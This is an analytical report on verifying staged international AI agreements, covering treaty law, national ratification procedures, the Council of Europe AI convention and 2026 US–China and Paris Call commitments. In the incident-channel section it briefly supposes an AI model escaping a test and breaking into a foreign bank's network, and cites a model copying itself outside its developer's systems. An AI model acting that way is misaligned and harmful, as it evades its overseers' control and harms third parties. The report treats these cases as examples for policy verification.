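# Verifying staged international AI agreements before national laws are passed

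## From signature to national law: what can be checked at each step

A staged agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreement between governments whose obligations begin at different times, each triggered by a date, an event or a finding. A government might promise to report its stock of AI chips within three months, to admit foreign inspectors to private data centres within a year, and to license large training runs (the computations that produce an AI model) after that. Ministers can often produce the report on their own authority, but inspections of private property and compulsory licences usually require a statute, which only a legislature can pass. The legislative gap is the time between the international promise and the national law that lets the government keep it.

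After a government signs an agreement but before it passes the national law, other governments will want to know whether it is keeping its promise. Verification means gathering evidence of what a party does and judging whether it matches what the party promised. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, and argues that states without it may have to forgo deals they would otherwise want. Before the law passes, the difficulty is partly legal, because inspectors may have no right to enter a building and the government that invited them may have no power to compel access.

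### The steps

Most of the rules on making treaties come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "framework", a "protocol" or an exchange of letters can qualify.

Negotiators first agree on a text, and their governments sign it. Signature alone can make a treaty binding if the negotiating states agree that it should. For important treaties, they usually make signature subject to ratification, the formal act by which a signatory state accepts the treaty as binding. Under the Convention, ratification is an international act, complete only when the state exchanges its instrument of ratification with the other side or deposits it with the treaty's depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the official records. Newspapers often use the word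 for a vote in parliament, but a government can win that vote and still withhold the instrument.

A treaty becomes binding on its parties when it enters into force. The treaty can set its own condition for this, but if it doesn't, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and has far more signatures than ratifications. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to a comment from the American Society of International Law (ASIL). A state that ratifies early must therefore wait for others to ratify before the convention binds it.

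The remaining steps are domestic. The legislature passes implementing legislation, the national law the state needs before it can carry out a treaty duty. A ministry or agency then writes regulations that specify thresholds, forms and deadlines. Finally, enforcing these rules requires inspectors, a budget and penalties.

A government can ask its legislature for the statute before ratifying, so that it never takes on an obligation it lacks the power to meet, or it can ratify first and legislate later. The order matters to the other parties because a government without the statute has usually broken no obligation before the agreement enters into force, but may be in breach from the day it does.

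### Who acts in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

In the United States, the President's officials negotiate and sign international agreements. A treaty in the constitutional sense then goes to the Senate, where two-thirds must consent, and the President ratifies it. The Senate may attach conditions, which the President must accept to ratify the treaty. Both houses of Congress pass any implementing statute, and federal agencies write and enforce the regulations.

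Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report, cites estimates that more than 90% of the international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements. These bind the country under international law just as treaties do, but they do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The President's authority to make one can come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the Constitution. An AI agreement that affects the military might not be able to take this route. When the Senate approved several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute, as amended, also generally bars such limits without a treaty or further legislation. It is unsettled whether a cap on military computing power would count as such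 a limit.

In the European Union, under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises negotiations, and the European Commission usually conducts them. The Council decides whether to sign the agreement and later whether to conclude it, which is the Union's counterpart of ratification. For most major agreements, it needs the European Parliament's consent before concluding. If the subject falls partly within the powers of the member states, they also become parties, and each ratifies by its own procedure, which can add years. The Commission proposes implementing law, and the Parliament and Council adopt it. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive needs a further national law in each. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a regulation, so the Union may already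 have much of the law it needs for some international promises on AI.

Under the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee, which legislates between the full congress's annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the President ratifies them in accordance with its decision. Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022) describes two earlier steps, added by regulations in force since January 2023. Before concluding a treaty that touches vital national interests, officials must report it to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Government lawyers must also review the text before signature and consult the Ministry of Justice if they find a conflict with Chinese law. On paper, this review should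 reveal such conflicts before anyone signs, whereas in the United States a conflict with domestic law might surface only when a bill reaches Congress.

Under the 1990 law, the treaties that must go to the Standing Committee include those that depart from Chinese law and any that the parties agree to make subject to ratification. A foreign negotiator who wants a formal decision in Beijing can therefore negotiate for a ratification clause. The Standing Committee must then publish the treaty in its bulletin.

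### Treaties that courts apply and treaties that need a statute

Even a ratified treaty in force may have no effect in a country's domestic law. American lawyers call a treaty provision self-executing if courts can apply it as it stands, and non-self-executing if Congress must first pass a statute. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), available on FindLaw.

José Medellín was a Mexican national on death row in Texas. The police had not told him that he could notify his consulate, a right under a treaty that the United States had ratified in 1969. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts in a memorandum to give effect to the judgment. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused, and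 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

In Medellín v. Texas, nobody disputed that the United States had an international obligation. The majority held that the obligation was not domestic law, because none of the treaties behind it was self-executing in this respect and Congress had passed no statute. It read the words "undertakes to comply" in the United Nations Charter as a commitment to future action by the political branches. It also held that the President could not turn such an obligation into domestic law. Only Congress can do that, though a President may still pursue compliance by other constitutional means.

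Until Congress passed a law to implement an AI treaty, a President could probably open the federal government's own computing sites to inspectors, but a private data centre owner who turned them away would have a strong case. Mulligan adds that lower courts have treated provisions that spend money, create crimes or raise revenue as non-self-executing, and a licensing scheme with an inspectorate and criminal penalties would involve at least two of those. If Congress never passes the statute, the United States may be in breach of the treaty while its domestic law stays the same. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison took opposite sides in 1796 on whether Congress has a duty to pass such laws, and no court has settled the question.

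Governments can avoid much of this with a political commitment, a promise that is not legally binding and needs no ratification. The Helsinki Accords, signed by 35 states in 1975 during the Cold War, were a commitment of this kind. Such a promise can take effect the day leaders announce it, but it cannot change existing law, and a state can abandon it without committing a legal breach. It may still leave a public record. Since September 2023, American law has required the Secretary of State to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress along with binding agreements, and to publish most of them within 120 days. The published material must cover any new statutory authority the government expects to need, which would officially disclose a gap in existing law. Classified texts and instruments that rest on military or intelligence authorities are exempt from publication, which could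 keep a good part of any AI deal out of public view.

### What states owe during the gap

Three articles of the Vienna Convention bear directly on the period between signature and the passage of national laws. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though its courts and executive branch generally treat it as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through consistent practice. But a witness told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2016 that the Senate considers the Convention to depart from customary law in important respects.

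Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already ratified has the same duty while it waits for entry into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. The duty is narrow. If a treaty will freeze each party's stock of AI chips at its level on the day of entry into force, a signatory that doubles its stock before then has arguably defeated the treaty's purpose, but one that carries out a single training run above some future limit probably has not. Article 18 also gives nobody a right to inspect, so a government that suspects a breach has to find evidence from outside.

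Under Article 25, states can make a stronger commitment by agreeing to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. Under the guidelines annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), provisional application creates a legally binding obligation unless the parties agree otherwise. A state that breaks this obligation incurs international responsibility and cannot use its national law as an excuse. The weakness is that a state can end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

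Negotiators can choose how much of a treaty to apply provisionally, before it enters into force. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) includes a clause from the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 under which a state may declare at signature that it will apply two named articles immediately. The EU and South Korea agreed to apply their 2010 trade agreement from the month after each had notified the other that its relevant procedures were complete. A 2009 agreement on a joint military force among members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, applied from signature "unless it contravenes the national laws of the Parties". A proviso like that makes early signature easier, but in an AI agreement it could recreate the gap between signature and national legislation. If national law gives no power to enter a private data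 centre, the government could accept provisional application in full and still have no obligation to provide inspections there.

Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A "party" is a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A minister can fairly explain inaction before entry into force by saying that parliament has not yet voted, but giving the same explanation afterward, for a duty already due, concedes the breach. The drafters of a staged agreement can reduce this problem by giving duties that need legislation a later start date. None of the three articles applies to political commitments.

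### Checking the law and checking the conduct

A verifier can look at legal milestones, which are public steps in lawmaking such as the introduction or passage of a bill. It can also look at conduct, meaning how many chips a country has installed and which models its companies have trained on them.

Legal milestones are easy to confirm, even in countries without open parliaments. In October 2025 the Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the Chinese legislature's Standing Committee had ratified judicial assistance treaties with Zimbabwe and Ethiopia. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, listed the agenda for the committee's session of 25 to 28 August, with ten bills, about a week ahead in its *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). However, the committee announced an emergency session in February only two days before it met, according to the website's *NPC Calendar*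 (2026).

Outsiders can also learn from published plans which laws are not coming soon. The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading. It places legislation on the "healthy development" of AI in a separate group of projects for research and drafting, to be taken up as circumstances allow. The plan gave foreign governments good reason to expect no general AI statute from Beijing that year, although it leaves room for additions. There is no comparable public record of the earlier report to the Party's Central Committee. In any country, it is much easier to confirm that a law has passed than to judge whether its definitions, exemptions and penalties meet the treaty's requirements.

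A state's conduct is harder to check. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which the state being checked helps to show that it is complying. Unilateral methods can reveal broadly how a country is investing in computing and power supply, but not reliably what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after about five years of serious effort.

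Evidence that a country has passed the required law cannot replace evidence of what its companies are doing, or vice versa. A treaty might require each party to license every training run above 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, a measure of the run's size). Suppose one country passes a licensing act on schedule but gives the new agency no staff and lets its companies train models above the threshold without licences. It has met the legal milestone but is not doing what it promised. Another country has not drafted a bill, but its only large AI company is short of chips and trains nothing near the threshold. Its conduct complies with the treaty, but nothing in its law would stop the company from starting an unlicensed run once it had enough chips.

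For a treaty that follows the usual order, with legislation last and no agreement on provisional application, the duties and evidence build up as follows.

| Step | What the state already owes | What others can already observe |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing under the treaty | Published drafts; large data centres and power supply, from outside |
| Signature | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose (Article 18) | The signature and usually the text; conduct, still from outside |
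| Ratification | The same restraint, unless entry into force is unduly delayed | The legislature's vote; deposit of the instrument |
| Entry into force | Every duty whose start date has come; national law is no excuse (Article 27) | The depositary's notice; declarations and inspections, as far as national law permits them |
| Implementing legislation | The same | Bills, votes and the final text |
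| Regulations | The same | Thresholds, deadlines and the name of the responsible agency |
| Enforcement | The same | Budgets, licences and penalties; chips and training runs, where inspectors have access |

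## The Council of Europe's AI convention: many signatures, few ratifications

The first binding international treaty on AI has been open for signature since September 2024 but is still not in force. It is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which covers the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg, is separate from the European Union and includes non-EU states such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine.

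*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes framework conventions as law-making treaties in which states usually agree on general principles first and add specific rules later. The AI convention's preamble accordingly allows for "further instruments" on particular issues. An amendment to the convention would take effect only after every party had accepted it, so governments that wanted stricter rules later would need another round of national approvals.

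### What the text requires

Article 1 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024, CETS No. 225) requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to it. Because of the word "maintain", a country may be able to comply without passing anything new. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is an aid to understanding and not an authoritative interpretation, confirms that laws older than the convention can be enough. Administrative steps, non-binding guidance and court decisions can also count. According to the report, the drafters wanted parties to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI and did not intend to create new ones.

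This makes it hard to say which legal milestones matter. If a treaty required a licensing act, other governments would know which bill to look for. Under this convention, a government with no AI statute can say that its data protection and anti-discrimination laws already meet the requirements, and a critic would have to go through the text article by article to show otherwise.

Some articles are specific enough for that exercise. If a city uses an AI system to decide who receives a welfare benefit, and the party's international obligations require a remedy, Article 14 calls for measures that give the people affected enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to a competent authority. Article 16 requires measures for managing risk, including, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers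 incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Other provisions are much looser. Article 12, for example, requires parties to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems, and almost any government could claim to be doing so.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time. As The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* recounts, the United States and its non-European allies pressed for this option. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered only federal agencies, and American negotiators wanted the treaty to take the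 same approach. The EU, whose AI Act covers both public and private bodies, compromised because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), expects exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" slightly overstates the private sector's treatment, since a party that chooses other measures must still address the risks. But that party largely sets its own standard, and other governments would have trouble holding it to more than it had declared.

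The security exclusions are broader. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company's training run for an unreleased model would therefore usually fall outside the convention, however large it was. Even if every party passed a full set of laws under the treaty, other governments would learn little from them about the chips and training runs that the previous section used as examples.

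### How the parties would review each other

The convention has no international inspectors. Its main forum is the Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the states that have joined, together with the EU, would discuss problems in applying the treaty, recommend how to interpret it and help settle disputes. The text gives the Conference no power to demand documents, visit a site or penalise anyone. If two parties disagree, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

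Each party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in public authorities and about the risks from private companies. Paul Meyer, in ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance*, objects that the convention sets no fixed schedule of meetings and no common template for reports, which leaves each state to decide much of what it discloses. The Conference could set a common template, because Article 24 lets it determine the format of reports. But the parties must first adopt rules of procedure by consensus, within twelve months of entry into force, so a single reluctant government might slow this down.

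Article 26 requires each party to establish or designate at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. These national bodies are the closest the convention comes to inspectors, since national law may allow them to demand records that no foreign official could see. But the convention lets each country define those powers.

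Hersey (2024), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in August 2024 that no state had yet submitted plans for such a body. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because the convention was still weeks from opening for signature and no government had any duty to create one.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, its decision-making body, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The convention opened for signature on 5 September and gained ten signatories that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. The Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026.

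A month earlier, on 15 May 2026, the EU had become the first signatory to ratify, at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). On 23 October 2026, the entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still showed 21 signatories and only one ratification.

The convention cannot be in force in December 2026. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. If four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the earliest possible date would be 1 February 2027. The Treaty Database's change log shows that its editors have recorded signatures and ratifications between four days and about a month after they happened. Even if the four ratifications had taken place about a month before 24 October and not yet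 been recorded, the earliest date would be 1 January 2027.

The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the convention needs but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the 27 EU countries has signed separately. A Council of Europe leaflet counts every member of the G7 group of large economies among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU.

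Fifteen of the current signatories are Council of Europe states that could supply the missing three, ranging from the United Kingdom and Ukraine to Andorra and San Marino. Four small European states could bring the treaty into force without ratification by the United States or the United Kingdom.

Some published accounts of the convention's ratification are wrong. An update dated August 2025 to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) said that the convention had met the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. None of them had, and France had not signed separately. In December 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) reported that no state had yet ratified.

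AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* reported that the convention had more than 50 signatories besides the EU's member states. In September 2024, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, forecast that the convention would enter into force in 2025. Ratifications can be confirmed in an official treaty record.

### Why the EU could go first

When the EU signed the convention, it planned to comply through its AI Act, which had entered into force a month before the signing ceremony. It therefore did not need to pass a new AI law before ratifying. When it ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act, and that other EU laws might contribute.

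Because common EU rules existed, the Union also had the authority to act for its members. The European Commission negotiated under a provision of the EU treaties that covers international agreements likely to affect such rules. The EU could then join as a single party without waiting for 27 national ratifications.

Even so, the process took 20 months. The first nine months passed before the European Commission, whose *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) are dated 3 June 2025, formally proposed that the EU conclude the convention. The proposed decision, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces in part, approved the treaty and the accompanying declarations together.

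The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The Council of the EU still had to approve, and the Union ratified two months later. A government that also has to draft and pass a law will probably take longer.

The United Kingdom signed on the same day as the EU but had no comparable statute. *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a commentary from London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, noted at the time that the government had only announced AI legislation. The government also had to lay the treaty before Parliament in order to ratify it.

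The United States also signed that day, although it had no general federal AI statute. It had President Biden's executive order, the kind of administrative measure that the convention allows a party to "maintain", but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. GPPi (2026) considers US ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely, although American officials played a significant part in the negotiations.

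Neither country strictly needs an AI law to ratify. Under the "adopt or maintain" formula, both could argue that their existing equality, privacy and consumer laws are enough. That argument would carry some legal risk, because other parties could dispute it once the convention was in force. The EU, by contrast, can point to a detailed regulation written for AI.

With only one ratification so far, it is hard to know how much the order of national law and ratification matters. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, seems to be taking a similar route. The news site Meta.mk reported at the time that the next steps would be a pre-ratification analysis and work to align the convention with national law.

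### "Expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer based in Washington, calls the convention "expressive hard law", an argument the Hungarian business news site Portfolio set out in September 2026. The convention is hard law in form because it is a treaty, not a recommendation or a code of ethics. In practice it is so far mainly a signal, since the institutions it provides for have not started work. Governments benefit as soon as they sign because they can say they support the first binding AI treaty. The text is also broad and flexible enough that signing does not require immediate, detailed changes at home.

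Portfolio's account also suggests why governments might prefer to stay at this stage. Entry into force would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, whose interpretations could gradually narrow a government's freedom to regulate, while competitors outside the treaty kept theirs. This could happen even though the Conference is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The explanation is plausible, but Portfolio cites no government that has given this reason.

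One objection to Jimoh's view is that signature already has a legal effect, a point Portfolio itself makes. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signatories must not defeat the treaty's purpose. News reports sometimes miss this. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026), for example, reported that signing merely expresses agreement with the convention's aims and has no binding force.

The reply is correct in law, but Article 18 seems to forbid little in this case. A signatory could undermine a freeze on chip stocks before it took effect, whereas the AI convention mainly requires parties to have suitable measures in place once it binds them. A signatory that has none in 2026, or repeals one, can still adopt them later. A government that systematically used AI to rig elections or persecute a minority might well defeat the convention's purpose, but it would probably already be violating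 older human rights treaties. Article 18 also does not establish a body to hear complaints.

So Jimoh's description fits the 20 signatories that have not ratified, but it fits the EU less well. The AI Act already binds companies in Europe, so ratification changed nothing for them. Once the convention is in force, however, its duty to "maintain" measures will add an international obligation to what is now only EU law. If a later Parliament and Council repealed the Act without an adequate replacement, the EU could be in breach of the convention. The constraint would be modest, because the EU could amend its declaration on private companies at any time or leave the convention on a little over three months' notice.

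### What others can check during the wait

Public records today contain some evidence of whether the signatories are preparing to comply, but no treaty body will help a government assess it.

| Evidence or procedure | Position before entry into force |
|---|---|
| Signatures, ratifications and declarations | Public; the Council of Europe's Secretary General must notify all signatories |
| National laws and bills | Usually public; no treaty body compares them with the convention |
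| National oversight bodies | No duty under the convention to create or designate one yet |
| Conference of the Parties | Not yet in existence |
| National reports | None due until two years after a signatory becomes a party |

The declarations on private companies are the most informative of these records. Norway declared at signature that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The EU has also made a declaration. The other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, can wait until they ratify to make theirs, and until they do, it is unclear what standard their treatment of companies should meet.

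Outsiders depend on sources outside the convention for evidence of conduct, such as court cases, journalists, campaign groups and regulators working under national law. Regulators in the EU can use the AI Act, including its powers to inspect AI models. A foreign government can read what these regulators publish, but the convention does not yet entitle it to ask for more. The convention also has no clause on provisional application, which could have made the reporting duty apply earlier.

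If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027. The parties would then have until May 2028 to agree on rules of procedure, and the first national reports would be due by May 2029. The EU's first report could therefore arrive three years after it ratified and nearly five years after it signed.

The delay also limits who can take part. For now, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the convention can sign it. Other countries, including China and India, can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

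Signatories could do some of the checking early. Any of them could publish a draft of its first report now, name its oversight body, or declare, as Norway has, how it will treat private companies. These steps don't require the convention to be in force, and most governments should be able to take them without a new law.

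## The US–China AI dialogue and the Paris Call: commitments made without legislatures

While the Council of Europe's convention was still being ratified, governments made other promises about AI that did not require ratification. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Six governments and ten companies signed a declaration called the Paris Call, and President Trump signed an accord with six American technology companies. None of these political commitments gives anyone a right to carry out inspections.

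### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies involved, recounts that American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

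Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in mid-May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that they had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that a formal dialogue would follow. Beijing presented the dialogue as an official outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society published its briefing. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit for the Council on Foreign Relations and found that Washington had promoted deals while Beijing had promoted a doctrine, and that they meant different things by "stability".

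The two governments' accounts were closer to each other in September. Officials discussed AI in the days before Xi's state visit to Washington of 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results afterwards. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list, which includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet has the same two items under other names. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes it as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a channel for "SI incidents".

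"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, and Yeni Safak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* adds that it was meant for "applicable technologies". NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term. China's own list kept the words "artificial intelligence". This may be only courtesy, but if the governments disagree about which systems count as "SI", they will also disagree about which incidents they promised to report.

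In a November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides' accounts differ most on this meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Global Times (2026), reporting from the Chinese side, writes that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks so that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi had used much the same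 general language at the White House in September. No written statement released after the Shenzhen talks contains the military promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The AI promise rests on one minister's television interview, although the leaders did issue a written joint declaration on nuclear war that day. After a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

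Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Russian newspaper AiF (2026) reported that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. As of 5 December, any AI outcome from the summit was still to come.

### Could anyone tell if the promises were broken?

Holding talks is the easiest promise to keep because officials on both sides can meet on their existing authority. If they do not meet by the agreed date, they have missed a deadline that both governments published. It is not publicly clear whether the November session took place. The word "next" in both lists suggests that the governments already counted earlier contacts as part of the dialogue, perhaps including the September talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as dialogue. Bessent's speech did not settle whether the November session took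 place, since he could have called the dialogue established without a formal session.

Governments can easily publicise their talks when they want to. A separate US–Chinese military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon announced the meeting, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, summarising the South China Morning Post, names the official who led each delegation. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreements, so the public could confirm little more than that the group had met.

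The two governments can also open the incident channel without a new law. Each can name a duty officer and connect a line, and together they can test it with drills. For example, American officials could send a practice alert at an unannounced hour and time how long someone with authority in Beijing took to answer. A slow or missing reply would be good evidence that the channel did not work, though only the two governments would have that evidence.

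Drills cannot show whether a government will report a real incident. Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a foreign bank's network, and the company shuts it down within the hour. If Washington sends no warning, Beijing will find out only through the bank, a leak or its own intelligence services. Washington might not know either. Asia Society describes US federal powers to monitor frontier models, the most capable ones, as practically non-existent, so the government's warning could depend on the company reporting the incident voluntarily.

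Even if an unreported incident later came to light, it might be hard to call the failure to report it a breach. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore say that the incident fell below the threshold. A written list of reportable events, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's systems, would largely remove that excuse, and the two governments could agree on one without legislation.

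A channel can also close when relations worsen. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but according to UA.News they made little use of it. The AI channel could face similar strains. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

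Exchanging testing methods is difficult because neither government has one agency with both the technical skill and the authority. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, most of the government's expertise in testing frontier models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI can describe its methods, but it tests companies' models only by voluntary arrangement and cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release but does not require it. In China, the Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments for generative AI services, but no single body both specialises in frontier risks and has authority across the ministries concerned.

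Bessent said only that he "expected" such an exchange, which is hardly a promise. Participants would know whether they had received anything useful but might have trouble proving that the other side had withheld something. The June order relies on a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, which American officials have reason not to share. They may also suspect the motives of Chinese researchers who argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model. Scholars have fewer such constraints, and some from the two countries have written a joint paper on verification methods.

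The two leaders can carry out human control of military decisions more easily than their other promises, but it is also the hardest promise for outsiders to check. As commander-in-chief, Trump can order the American armed forces to keep a person involved in these decisions, and Xi can do the same as chair of China's Central Military Commission. Biden had used executive action for nuclear weapons, in a national security memo issued the month before the Lima understanding, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

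However, Bessent gave more than one version of the military promise. In the first, humans take part in "any" military decision that an AI system makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes another version from the same interview, in which no "major military operation" starts without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would violate the first version but probably not the second. Neither version specifies what the human has to do, so an officer who approved every machine recommendation within two seconds would still be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

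The evidence of a breach would lie in command software, orders and logs, all of which are secret. Satellite photographs can show the damage from a strike but not whether a person approved it. Intelligence services might learn something from intercepted messages or a defector but would be reluctant to publish it. Visible preparations are weak evidence either way. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but a force can use many drones and still keep people in charge of major operations.

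### The Paris Call and the White House accord

France led the Paris Call, published on 9 November 2026. Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed it, as did companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to the Canadian broadcaster Global News, the signatories promise "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI. They also plan a public repository of non-sensitive information from risk assessments, in a standard format so that readers can compare models. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) adds that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

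The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of 29 September is a domestic document, but it is relevant to international commitments because it covers companies whose conduct the US government might one day have to answer for. Trump signed the single page with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

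| Promise | Who can keep it under existing powers | What would show a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call: early warnings | Governments, for what they know; companies, for their own models | An incident that emerges without a warning | The other signatories, and the public if the incident becomes news |
| Paris Call: public repository | Governments and companies together | Missing or empty entries, once the repository exists | Anyone |
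| Paris Call: outside testing "where appropriate" | Companies | Almost nothing, since a company can call a test inappropriate | The company and any tester it approached |
| Accord: internal controls and checks | Companies | Known faults that staff leave unrepaired | Company staff and the external auditor |
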